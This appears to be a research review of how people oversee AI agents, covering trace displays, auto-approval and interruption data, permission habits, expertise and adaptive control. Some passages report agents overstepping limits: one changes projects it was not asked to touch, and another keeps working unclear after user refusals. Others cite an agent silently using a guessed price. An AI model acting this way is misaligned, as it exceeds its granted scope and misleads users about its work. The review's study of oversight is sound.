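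Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays, which they made by hand for a set of finished tasks instead of programming the agent to produce them. Participants saw three answers with each display, two wrong and one right. They judged whether each answer was correct and could open the full trace at any time.

| Display | What the user sees | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly | Average time |
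|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A short explanation with underlined phrases that open the supporting screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants were best at spotting wrong answers with the specification and worst with the flowchart, but each display was used for different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The specification also took them the longest. They opened the full trace eight times with it, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations, because a list of requirements doesn't explain how the agent did the task. One participant found the specification so confusing that they mainly checked the full trace.

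On average, participants liked the specification best and Magentic-UI's ordinary trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the ordinary trace came first, because it had the most detail. So people may not prefer the display they think is best for checking answers.

### Why a sensible process persuades

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. This is a fair way to judge the agent's plan, but it doesn't show whether the agent carried the plan out properly. In the aquarium task, the agent set out to find the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes, as a careful person would, but it used a guess for one of the prices.

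A summary keeps the plan and drops the details, so it tends to omit the step that contains the error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about approving plans, since a user who sees only the high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in one of the agent's actions. The flowchart, which focused on the process, had this weakness. Evidence could also mislead users. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of.

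The full trace contains the estimated price, but users would have to read nearly all of the page visits, screenshots and explanations to be sure of finding it. If that takes longer than looking up the tickets on their own, they have gained nothing from the agent. Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had stopped reading the reasoning their agents displayed because it took too much time or attention. One said that following it closely turned them from a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

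Neither version shows what the agent failed to do. A trace can be complete and accurate but omit the recipes further down the page, because the agent never saw them. One participant complained that citations lead users to check an answer against the agent's own sources, when other sources might disagree. The specification was more helpful in this respect, because users could at least see from an unticked requirement that the agent had found nothing.

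### A faster check that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full trace and added a specification to guide users through it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. In the aquarium task, a user could go straight from an assumption about the child's ticket to the page where the agent had looked for the price.

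Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use a web browser freely.

The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results typically vary, with a small correction for sample size. In this study, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the 41-second saving gives a *g* of −0.65. The confidence interval includes zero, so the new display may have made no real difference to speed.

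Accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one (*g* = 0.18), or 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. On the paper's averages, participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them find errors. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that participants had rejected when using the old display.

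Participants who missed an error were more confident with the new display than with the old one, averaging 4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale (*g* = 0.85). With the old display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were less confident than those who rightly accepted one (3.6 compared with 5.1), and their doubt could have prompted them to look again. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident (4.8 and 4.7). There were only 11 missed errors with each display, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar lack of connection between programmers' confidence and whether they caught defects.

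The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work, so any requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace also got a tick in the checklist. The user then saw the same mistake twice and could take the second as confirmation of the first. One participant said the tick made the system look "100% confident".

Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine of the 12 checked details such as the arithmetic, and some checked that the screenshots matched the text, while missing errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, both checks could pass without revealing that the price was a guess.

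The experiment may understate how much the display could help, because many participants used the browser to carry out the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not do this in everyday life. People who check less might gain more from a good guide, or they might just look at the ticks. All the participants worked for a technology company and had used agents before, so the results may not hold for beginners.

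### Precautions users take for themselves

People who use web agents outside the laboratory have worked out their own ways to limit the damage when agents go wrong. *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 221 Reddit posts about such failures and interviews with 14 users. The study can't show how common any problem or precaution is, because the researchers chose posts that described failures.

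Some users watched the agent closely, stepped in when an action looked risky, or made it wait for confirmation before doing anything sensitive. These precautions have the drawbacks already described, and slow agents make them worse. One Reddit user reported that an agent spent over two hours on a task that would have taken three minutes by hand. Users complained that constant requests for confirmation made them feel they might as well do the job themselves. One interviewee wanted the agent to ask only at "critical junctures".

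Other precautions work even when nobody is watching. Users gave the agent blank or made-up personal data, ran it on a spare device or in an isolated virtual machine, restricted it to one folder, or capped its running time and computing costs. An agent that has only a false address can't leak the real one, even if the user misses a dark pattern designed to collect it. However, that agent also can't have anything delivered to the user.

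Some people avoided using an agent, either for certain tasks or altogether. One interviewee deliberately kept it away from sensitive business documents but could still use it for other work. A Reddit user had never tried one because verification looked like too much trouble. Only the Reddit user was put off by the burden of supervision, a difference that usage figures alone would not show.

### What a better display can repair

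The specification suggests that a display can help users find evidence. It can take them to the right screenshot, distinguish information the agent couldn't find from information that contradicts the answer, and show assumptions that would otherwise be hard to find in the trace. Participants particularly valued the list of assumptions. A user who reads "child's ticket price estimated" knows what to check without going through forty steps.

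However, the researchers wrote those lists by hand. A working product would have to generate them, and an agent that treats its guess as a fact may not list it as an assumption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose using separate AI judges to track requirements and assumptions while the agent works. They did not test this, and the judges would also make mistakes.

A display also can't show information the agent never looked for. Several participants in the third study wanted a search engine so they could check whether something was missing, and one said that they could verify particular facts but not whether the search had been complete. A display can show questions that depend on the user, such as whether the family goes to the aquarium at weekends, but it can't answer them. Participants wanted to go further by changing an assumption and having the agent redo the affected steps, which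 would make checking a form of shared control.

Listing an agent's assumptions also helps less when the user has to check them before the agent acts. If the question is about aquarium prices, the user can read the list afterwards and lose only a few minutes if an assumption is wrong. Before a payment or an email, the agent has to show the list and wait for approval. The list then becomes part of a permission prompt, which users can approve without reading.

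## How experience and expertise change the supervision of coding agents

A list of the agent's assumptions only helps someone who can tell which ones are wrong, and long practice with agents doesn't teach that skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python asking a coding agent for a Python script to reconcile accounts. The accountant tells the agent exactly which rules the script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. That makes the accountant an expert for this task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner.

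The accountant has domain expertise but may have little tool experience, while someone else may have run hundreds of sessions with the agent and know nothing about accounting. Domain expertise also depends on the task, so the accountant would be a novice if they asked for a video game. Researchers can measure tool experience by counting sessions or months, but they have to infer domain expertise from what people write and do. Anthropic has published a large study of each.

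### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to more than 40% among users with 750 previous sessions.

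Users who no longer approve actions can still interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic counted these interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, users who turn off approvals have not necessarily disengaged. Anthropic also argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

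The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users do not intervene. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds and many turns presumably needed no correction, so this doesn't prove neglect. But the case for active monitoring depends on a difference of four percentage points, which could have other causes.

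### Other explanations for the same figures

Longer turns are one possible cause. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can work longer, which gives the user more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption is the same in every minute, a turn that lasts 1.84 times as long would raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watches more closely. Anthropic's post doesn't compare turn lengths for new and experienced users.

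Experienced users may approve fewer actions and interrupt more often simply because they give the agent harder tasks. Users interrupted Claude Code more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might explain the rise in interruptions. Approving each step is also less practical on such tasks. In tool calls made through Anthropic's API, which lets developers connect their own software to its models, people were involved in up to 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

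People who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. The study included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached that number before the study appeared five months later had averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, 20 of them auto-approve from the beginning, and nobody changes their habits. If 60 of the 80 who approve by hand stop using the agent and only 5 of the 20 auto-approvers do, 15 of the remaining 35 users auto-approve. The departures alone have raised the rate from 20% to 43%.

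People who keep using a coding agent differ from those who only try one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft engineers who gained access to GitHub's Copilot CLI, and counted them as staying if they used the agent on at least five of the first 14 days. Engineers who, before the rollout, had created two or more pull requests a week were more likely to stay than those who had created none. Those who had used Copilot in their code editor had 49% to 83% higher odds of trying the new agent, depending on how much they had used the editor version, but 12% to 15% lower odds of staying. The engineers who remained were already a selected group after two weeks, a far shorter period than 750 sessions would take.

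The same problem affects research on chatbots. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026) found that people who had joined Claude.ai at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Adjusting for the task, model, country and other factors reduced the difference to about four points. Practice may have made the longer-term users better at using the chatbot, but the report warns that its data leave out people who joined and then left.

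Even if individual users do change, group averages can't show that the users who auto-approve are the ones who monitor. For example, in a group of 100 experienced users, 40 could auto-approve and never monitor the agent, while 60 approve by hand and interrupt 15% of turns. If everyone has the same number of turns, the group interrupts 9% of turns overall, and none of those interruptions come from users who auto-approve.

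Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff were gaining experience, but the agent was also improving, so they may have had less to correct.

### Whether interruptions come at the right moment

A higher interruption rate is limited evidence of oversight because most interruptions don't correct the agent. Anthropic used a model to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to add context or correct the agent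 in about 3% of turns. We don't know how many turns needed a correction.

Users make most of their corrections after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to another 45.7% in a later message, often to correct the agent or report that something didn't work. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss about nine tenths of the objections in these sessions. However, later objections come too late for actions the agent can't undo. A model classified the messages, and developers who publish their sessions may not be typical.

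Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether people who loosen one control tighten another. They asked developers how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, from planning to documentation, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairings of activity and action type, developers who gave agents more independence also approved actions without close review more often. In 110 further comparisons, these developers were not significantly more likely to use any particular safeguard.

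These answers are self-reported, and the survey compared levels of autonomy rather than levels of experience. Developers may compensate for granting more autonomy by watching more closely, since 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But the results give no reason to assume that users who grant more freedom compensate in other ways.

Some experienced users probably monitor their agents well. To find out how many, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and plant errors in the agent's work, as Anthropic did with its testers' permission prompts. They could then see whether experienced users interrupt more often when the work contains an error.

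### When the agent stops to ask

Users don't have to notice every problem if the agent stops to ask about some of them. According to Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, it also stopped itself more often than people interrupted it.

Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%), or get approval before acting (11%). Offering a choice between approaches is more like asking a question about the plan than asking for permission, and the user may well know the answer.

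Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, report that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. The two findings are compatible because users interrupt only about one turn in twenty, so an agent could ask questions more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely.

Many developers want more of these questions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted the agent to check in when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code. However, the most common reason for intervening (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. An agent that doesn't notice its misunderstanding won't ask about it, so the user still has to catch it. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

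### How practitioners decide what to permit

Session records show what people did but rarely why. Salerno and colleagues interviewed practitioners about their reasons between June and August 2026 and based a survey on the answers. Half of the interviewees worked in Sweden and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. Nine were senior, six mid-level and three junior. About 61% of the survey respondents had used AI assistants for more than a year.

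Most of these practitioners judged permission requests by rules of thumb instead of working out everything an action might do. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. About four in five were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment or if the limits of its access were clear. Two thirds (67.3%) were less willing if the request did not match the task. 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about full administrator rights. One interviewee asks why a deletion is needed and, if the reason is good, prefers to do it by hand.

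These rules require less knowledge than reading a command line by line, but a user still needs enough domain expertise to see that a request doesn't belong to the task. The rules can also fail when the agent has permission but does more than the user meant. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another refused several requests during debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

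Experience with the tools often made these practitioners less attentive. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. In the survey, 31.8% said they supervise less closely once the agent has performed reliably several times. In Anthropic's usage data, such people would appear as experienced users who auto-approve, although they hadn't replaced approval with monitoring. But one interviewee had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

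However, developers who knew about the dangers were not generally more careful. Among those in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents. Awareness is unlikely to make people careless, so the result may reflect another difference between the groups, such as the kind of work they do.

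### When the reasoning goes unread

Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 67% look at the agent's reasoning, logs or record of steps to understand what it did. But 42.1% sometimes reduce or skip their review of the reasoning because they are tired, have little time or have too much to read. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and release it if it worked. Another found that the reasoning had disappeared by the time the final answer arrived.

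People may overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The difference may arise because interviewers can ask for details that a tick-box questionnaire leaves out. Several interviewees said they understood what they could see, such as changes to files, but not how the agent decided what to do or when to ask permission.

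When asked what they would change, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could use, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. One respondent wanted to confine the agent to selected folders and tools so that they would not have to pay constant attention. Interviewees suggested clearer risk levels, separate settings for each project and a single place to see which permissions were active. Most of these changes would let people set limits in advance or investigate the agent's actions later, without answering more prompts. But 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask every time.

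Salerno and colleagues' survey collected too little background information to compare junior and senior respondents, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. Because the respondents work in software, the results provide little evidence about people in other fields, such as accountants.

### Rating expertise from a transcript

Anthropic's June study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around.

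A model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

Most permission prompts are about execution, so users have to approve or reject the part of the work they usually leave to the agent. The accountant can explain how to match payments with invoices but may have no opinion on a command that installs a Python library. This may be another reason people reject plans more often than individual actions.

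The agent typically took about 12 actions and produced 3,200 words of output in response to an expert's prompt, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Experts therefore had more to check after each prompt. They did not necessarily give up approval, because a user can send one precise instruction and then approve all 12 actions separately.

The raw figures also exaggerate how much expertise itself matters, because much of the gap between novices and experts seems to come from differences in the type and value of the work, the users' occupations or the models. After adjustment for these factors and the month, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

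### Success, trouble and giving up

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as a passing test, code saved to the project's history or the user's confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained evidence such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. A troubled session counted as abandoned if it failed and produced no code.

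| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

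These rates come from comparing sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users from the same broad occupational group. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may bring most of the benefit.

The user's profession mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Lacking programming training may therefore hinder the accountant less than not knowing the accounts would.

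Part of the link between expertise and success may come from how Anthropic measured them, because models rated both from the same transcript. For example, a user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and the passing tests then provide evidence of success. If the agent keeps correcting the user, the user looks less expert and the session may also look less successful. Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatically recorded data, such as whether code had changed, and against a stronger model. But it notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human ratings to be a reliable standard.

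A session can also count as a verified success without effective oversight, because a faulty program can pass its checks, as the billing program in the laboratory study did. In that study, better programmers caught more defects, but frequent users of agents did not do detectably better.

The abandonment figures capture a type of disengagement that approval rates don't. A novice who hits an error may not know whether the request was unclear, the agent made a mistake or the task was impossible. Approving the next action doesn't help them find out, so they may leave. But some novices who abandoned a session may have had good reasons to stop, or may have returned later in a new one. The 19% figure applies only to troubled sessions, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of all novices give up.

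### What novices may need

Inexperienced users can keep control when the task is within their ability. *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a study of software developers, describes junior developers who limited AI to small, targeted edits in code they already knew. Two formed an idea of the right answer before asking the AI. Another stopped it from generating unneeded test data. Juniors' confidence in their ability to evaluate AI-written code varied more than seniors'. Juniors rated it from 2 to 5 out of 5, while every senior chose 3 or above.

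Long professional experience can also lead people to keep tighter control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) draws on 13 field observations and a survey of 99 people. Developers with at least three years of professional experience planned the work, supervised actively and gave agents only a few tasks at a time, although they didn't always read the code. This is compatible with the rise in auto-approval among Claude Code's long-term users, because years spent programming and sessions spent with an agent are different kinds of experience.

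The June study suggests that novices may need help specifying what a good result must do, choosing what to verify and deciding what to try after a failure. More practice with the agent's controls would not necessarily teach them these skills. The accountant needs little help with the reconciliation rules but may need a plain explanation of a risky command. A long-term user who moves to an unfamiliar subject may be in more danger than either, because they could keep auto-approving when they can no longer judge the result.

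We don't know whether such help would work. Experts may succeed more often because they are more persistent, have clearer projects or can ask knowledgeable colleagues, none of which a checklist provides. We also can't tell from the data whether short runs of five actions protect novices from mistakes or merely slow them down. Researchers could give the help to randomly chosen novices, then count the errors they find as well as the sessions they finish.

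The results may not carry over to other professions either. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, and that users may be slower to stop approving actions in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

The February figures also describe people who began with manual approval and chose to switch away from it. Anthropic has now made auto mode the default on several plans, so many new users start without most of the approval prompts and have less chance to learn which actions the agent usually takes.

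## Fitting the amount of control to the user

An agent that asks everybody the same questions will ask an accountant about shell commands and an engineer about month-end rules. It could instead ask each person only about what they can judge, but then someone has to decide which questions each person gets. Under adaptable control, the user decides, for example by choosing a permission mode before the agent starts. Under adaptive control, the system decides and changes its behaviour to suit the task or the person. *MOSAAIC* (2025), a framework for creative work with AI, describes adaptive systems that monitor a person's mental workload, emotional state or expertise.

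The two can also be mixed. The user might set limits within which the system adjusts itself, or the system might propose a change for the user to accept. Claude Code's auto mode is a simple mixture. The user turns it on, but the software brings back permission prompts after repeated blocks, regardless of what the user knows.

People seem to like adjusting an AI's behaviour themselves. In an experiment with 116 online participants, *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) found that most preferred an AI partner whose behaviour they could set, and judged it more predictable and effective. The participants were playing a cooperative game, so the result doesn't show that people choose settings that help them catch errors. Adaptable control also gives users the extra work of choosing the settings.

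### What can vary

The most obvious thing to vary is which actions need the user's consent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a user who lists these actions, such as anything involving a login screen, before the agent starts. In one version of the experiment in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), the agent decided which messages needed consent. It held those that seemed to contain sensitive information until the participant approved them, and sent the rest without asking.

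An agent can also group its requests for approval. If it has to copy 40 invoices, it can ask 40 times or once for the whole batch. A single request saves time when the invoices are alike, but the approval also covers any odd one among them.

The wording of permission requests can also vary with the user's expertise. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short answers in plain language that explain the basic concepts, while experts want dense answers that start with the conclusion and use technical terms freely. That paper is about answers to questions, but permission requests could follow the same pattern. An engineer might see "overwrites the production database", while an accountant might see "replaces the records your colleagues are using now".

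The trace can be long or short, but a more convenient trace is not necessarily safer. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, the improved display made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them find more errors. Finally, either the user or the agent can start a handover. Novices are less likely to notice a reason to take over, so they depend more on the agent to stop and ask.

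A single switch from "manual" to "automatic" would change all of these together, but a novice may well need fewer approvals and more explanation at the same time.

### Fixed and changing autonomy in a simulated office

*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compared fixed and adaptive control in a computer game, using an agent that followed hand-written rules. A participant and a simulated robot sorted deliveries of documents, books and rubbish from opposite sides of a counter. Only the participant could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch their labels, so neither could finish the task alone. Participants could see only part of the room. The team earned five points for each completed folder or shelved book and one for each piece of rubbish thrown away. They missed a delivery if nobody answered the doorbell in time.

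Each of the 50 participants worked with one version of the robot, ten people per version, for three eight-minute rounds. The versions differed in how the robot behaved when it ran out of work or noticed something more urgent.

| Version | What the robot did | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Stopped, or carried on regardless, until it received a command | 206 |
| Low | Asked what to do | 197 |
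| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for confirmation | 203 |
| High | Acted, then told the participant | 211 |
| Adaptive | Switched between these behaviours | 220 |

The adaptive robot's rules took account of how confident it was, what would happen if it failed, what the participant seemed to be doing, which of them was better at the job, and whether the participant would have to change plans. For example, it fetched a label without asking when it was confident about the colour, but asked when it was unsure.

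Teams had the highest average score with the adaptive robot, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that teams performed best with it. The average was nine points higher than with the high-autonomy robot, about a quarter of the typical variation in scores within a group. Teams did accept significantly more deliveries with these two robots, which could answer the door without waiting for permission.

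Participants' responses to the robots' messages may be more informative than the scores. The low-autonomy robot asked 2,181 questions in 30 rounds, or about nine a minute, and participants responded to 27% of them. Some said they missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. The moderate robot made 1,134 suggestions, and participants accepted 66%. The adaptive robot made 622, and they accepted 42%. Making fewer suggestions did not make people more receptive, perhaps because a larger share of the suggestions were unwelcome. Participants disliked being told to do something else, and one complained of requests "going against my own plans".

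The game contained hardly any serious errors, so it provides little evidence about catching them. When the robot brought the wrong label, participants could often use that label on a different document. The robot also adapted to events in the office rather than to its partner's skill, so the study doesn't show whether a novice and an expert should have had different robots.

### Predicting when people switch

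A system that adapts to the user has to detect when the user wants more or less control. Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with eight members of a chess club, who ranged from novices to advanced players. They played hand-and-brain chess, a variant in which one partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the other (the hand) decides where it goes. On each turn, the participant chose a role, and an AI teammate of intermediate strength took the other.

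After four short practice positions, each participant played one full game while a webcam recorded their face and tracked their gaze. The researchers analysed 381 choices, leaving out first moves and positions that were already won or lost. Participants changed roles 133 times. Before they changed roles, their gaze was more spread out and less regular than before other turns, and the position was slightly more critical. They also looked a little more surprised, but this difference was not significant.

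In interviews, participants said they often let the AI pick the piece when they had too many options or didn't know what to do. They preferred to pick it themselves when a valuable piece was in danger. Before the game, they had said which role they would prefer with partners of different strengths, but only three of the eight followed those preferences. A questionnaire about preferred control may therefore be a poor way to choose a user's settings.

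The researchers next trained a model to predict each change from gaze, facial expression, time and the state of the game. They dropped one participant with unreliable gaze data, which left 361 choices. The model's best accuracy was 64.7%. Always predicting "no change" would have been right 64.5% of the time, since participants kept the same role in 233 of those choices. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the model on one-second slices of each turn, which gave long turns more weight.

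Unlike that program, the model identified some changes. Its best F1 score was 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes the model found. But the training and test data came from the same seven games, so the model already had examples of how each person played and would probably be less accurate for someone new.

Participants' moves were also worse on turns when they changed roles, by about a tenth of a pawn on average. The harder positions on those turns may explain this, but a user may also ask for control at a bad time. Even if a system predicted every role change perfectly, its predictions would not show whether a change was wise.

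### Amazon's framework for stepping back

The Amazon Science article *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* proposes that agents adjust how much they involve the user. It distinguishes the user's involvement (how much effort they put into directing or monitoring the agent) from the AI's salience (how noticeable it is) and its activity (what it does, whether or not anyone sees it).

The article then describes three ways of working. In "done with me", the user and agent work back and forth on something like a complex document. In "done for me", the user sets a task, such as researching competitors, and sees little until the report arrives. "Done under me" covers help that users may not notice, such as predictive text. *Human-AI Coordination Zones*, which develops a similar framework from 60 commercial AI applications, adds "done without me". One task can move between these arrangements,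 so that the user is heavily involved when setting the goal, less involved while the agent works, and more involved again when reviewing the result.

Amazon's prototype adjusts the amount of control automatically. A second agent monitors the task's complexity, the apparent risk and how comfortable the user seems. If the user is a beginner or the data is sensitive, the system adds explanations and approval steps. It may notify the user of the change, which the user can override. The settings return to normal when confidence recovers or the task ends.

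Amazon Science reports that early tests with users supported the idea, but it quotes participants and gives no figures. Some participants appreciated the guidance, while others found the most talkative setting exhausting. One wanted to see the plan before the agent acted but found it "too annoying" to approve everything. The article doesn't say whether anyone caught more errors.

Extra approval steps are of doubtful benefit to beginners, who are the least able to judge what they are approving, though the added explanations may help them judge. The article also counts it as a success that several participants didn't notice the adjustments until somebody pointed them out. That is fine for a menu's layout, but a user who doesn't notice that an approval step is gone may assume the agent will still ask before it deletes something.

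### No direct test, but a useful warning

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people catch more of a current AI agent's errors when the agent adapts oversight to their expertise. Two papers address related questions. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) studied how people perceive shopping advisers that adapt to their knowledge. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) used a simplified maze to study whether agents involve a person more when that person is better at the task, and warns against using its findings to justify less oversight in high-stakes settings.

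The closest evidence comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), which observed how experts and novices used the same agent. The participants were 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicted which employees would leave a firm. The instructions explained that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute.

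Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used for its predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who works short hours as likely to leave, then uses people's hours to predict who will leave. Its predictions will almost always match its own labels, but this gives no evidence about who actually leaves.

Nine novices and six experts got as far as building a model. Seven of the novices' models and four of the experts' had this flaw, and none of those 11 people noticed it. In the whole study, only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists.

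Experts understood their own results better on average, scoring 51% on questions about the work compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One had passed the whole job to several agents, ignored their reasoning and run out of time to review the output. Whatever their expertise, people who stayed more involved understood more of the work but finished less of it.

Ma and colleagues propose that agents could infer a user's expertise, then point out judgements a novice is skipping or suggest the question an expert would ask next. They also recommend smaller steps and compulsory check-ins. They present the study as a source of hypotheses and leave later research to test whether such support works.

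### Moving a firm's accounts

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves a firm's accounts to a new system in 120 actions, six of them consequential. If the user approves every action at ten seconds each, the approvals would take 20 minutes. If the user spends three minutes on the plan and one minute on each consequential action, and leaves the rest to the agent, the review would take nine minutes. The user would also have six times as long to think about each consequential action.

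The other 114 actions, such as reading old records and converting dates, run on a copy of the accounts under automated screening. The saving depends on the system picking the right six. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that an agent may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. If the system missed consequential actions at the 17% rate Anthropic measured for overeager actions in March, about one of the six would run without anyone reviewing it.

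The nine-minute figure also applies only if one person can judge everything. The table shows how to assign the decisions for three users who can't: an office assistant who is a novice in both accounting and programming, an accountant who does not program, and an engineer who does not know accounting.

| Consequential action | If the assistant runs the agent | If the accountant runs it | If the engineer runs it |
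|---|---|---|---|
| Match old account categories to new ones | An accountant decides | Accountant decides | An accountant decides |
| Merge supplier records that look like duplicates | An accountant decides | Accountant decides | An accountant decides |
| Enter the opening balances | Software compares the totals, then an accountant decides | Software compares the totals, then the accountant decides | Software compares the totals, then an accountant decides |
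| Connect the new system to the firm's bank | An engineer decides | An engineer decides | Engineer decides |
| Import the records into the live system | Software tests the import on a copy, then an engineer decides | Software tests the import on a copy, then an engineer decides | Software tests the import on a copy, then the engineer decides |
| Delete the old records | Assistant confirms after an accountant and an engineer agree | Accountant confirms after an engineer checks the backup | Engineer checks the backup and confirms after an accountant agrees |

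All three users still review the plan, because each may know something that changes it. The accountant can correct the date the new books start, the engineer can ask for a backup, and the assistant may know that one branch has already moved.

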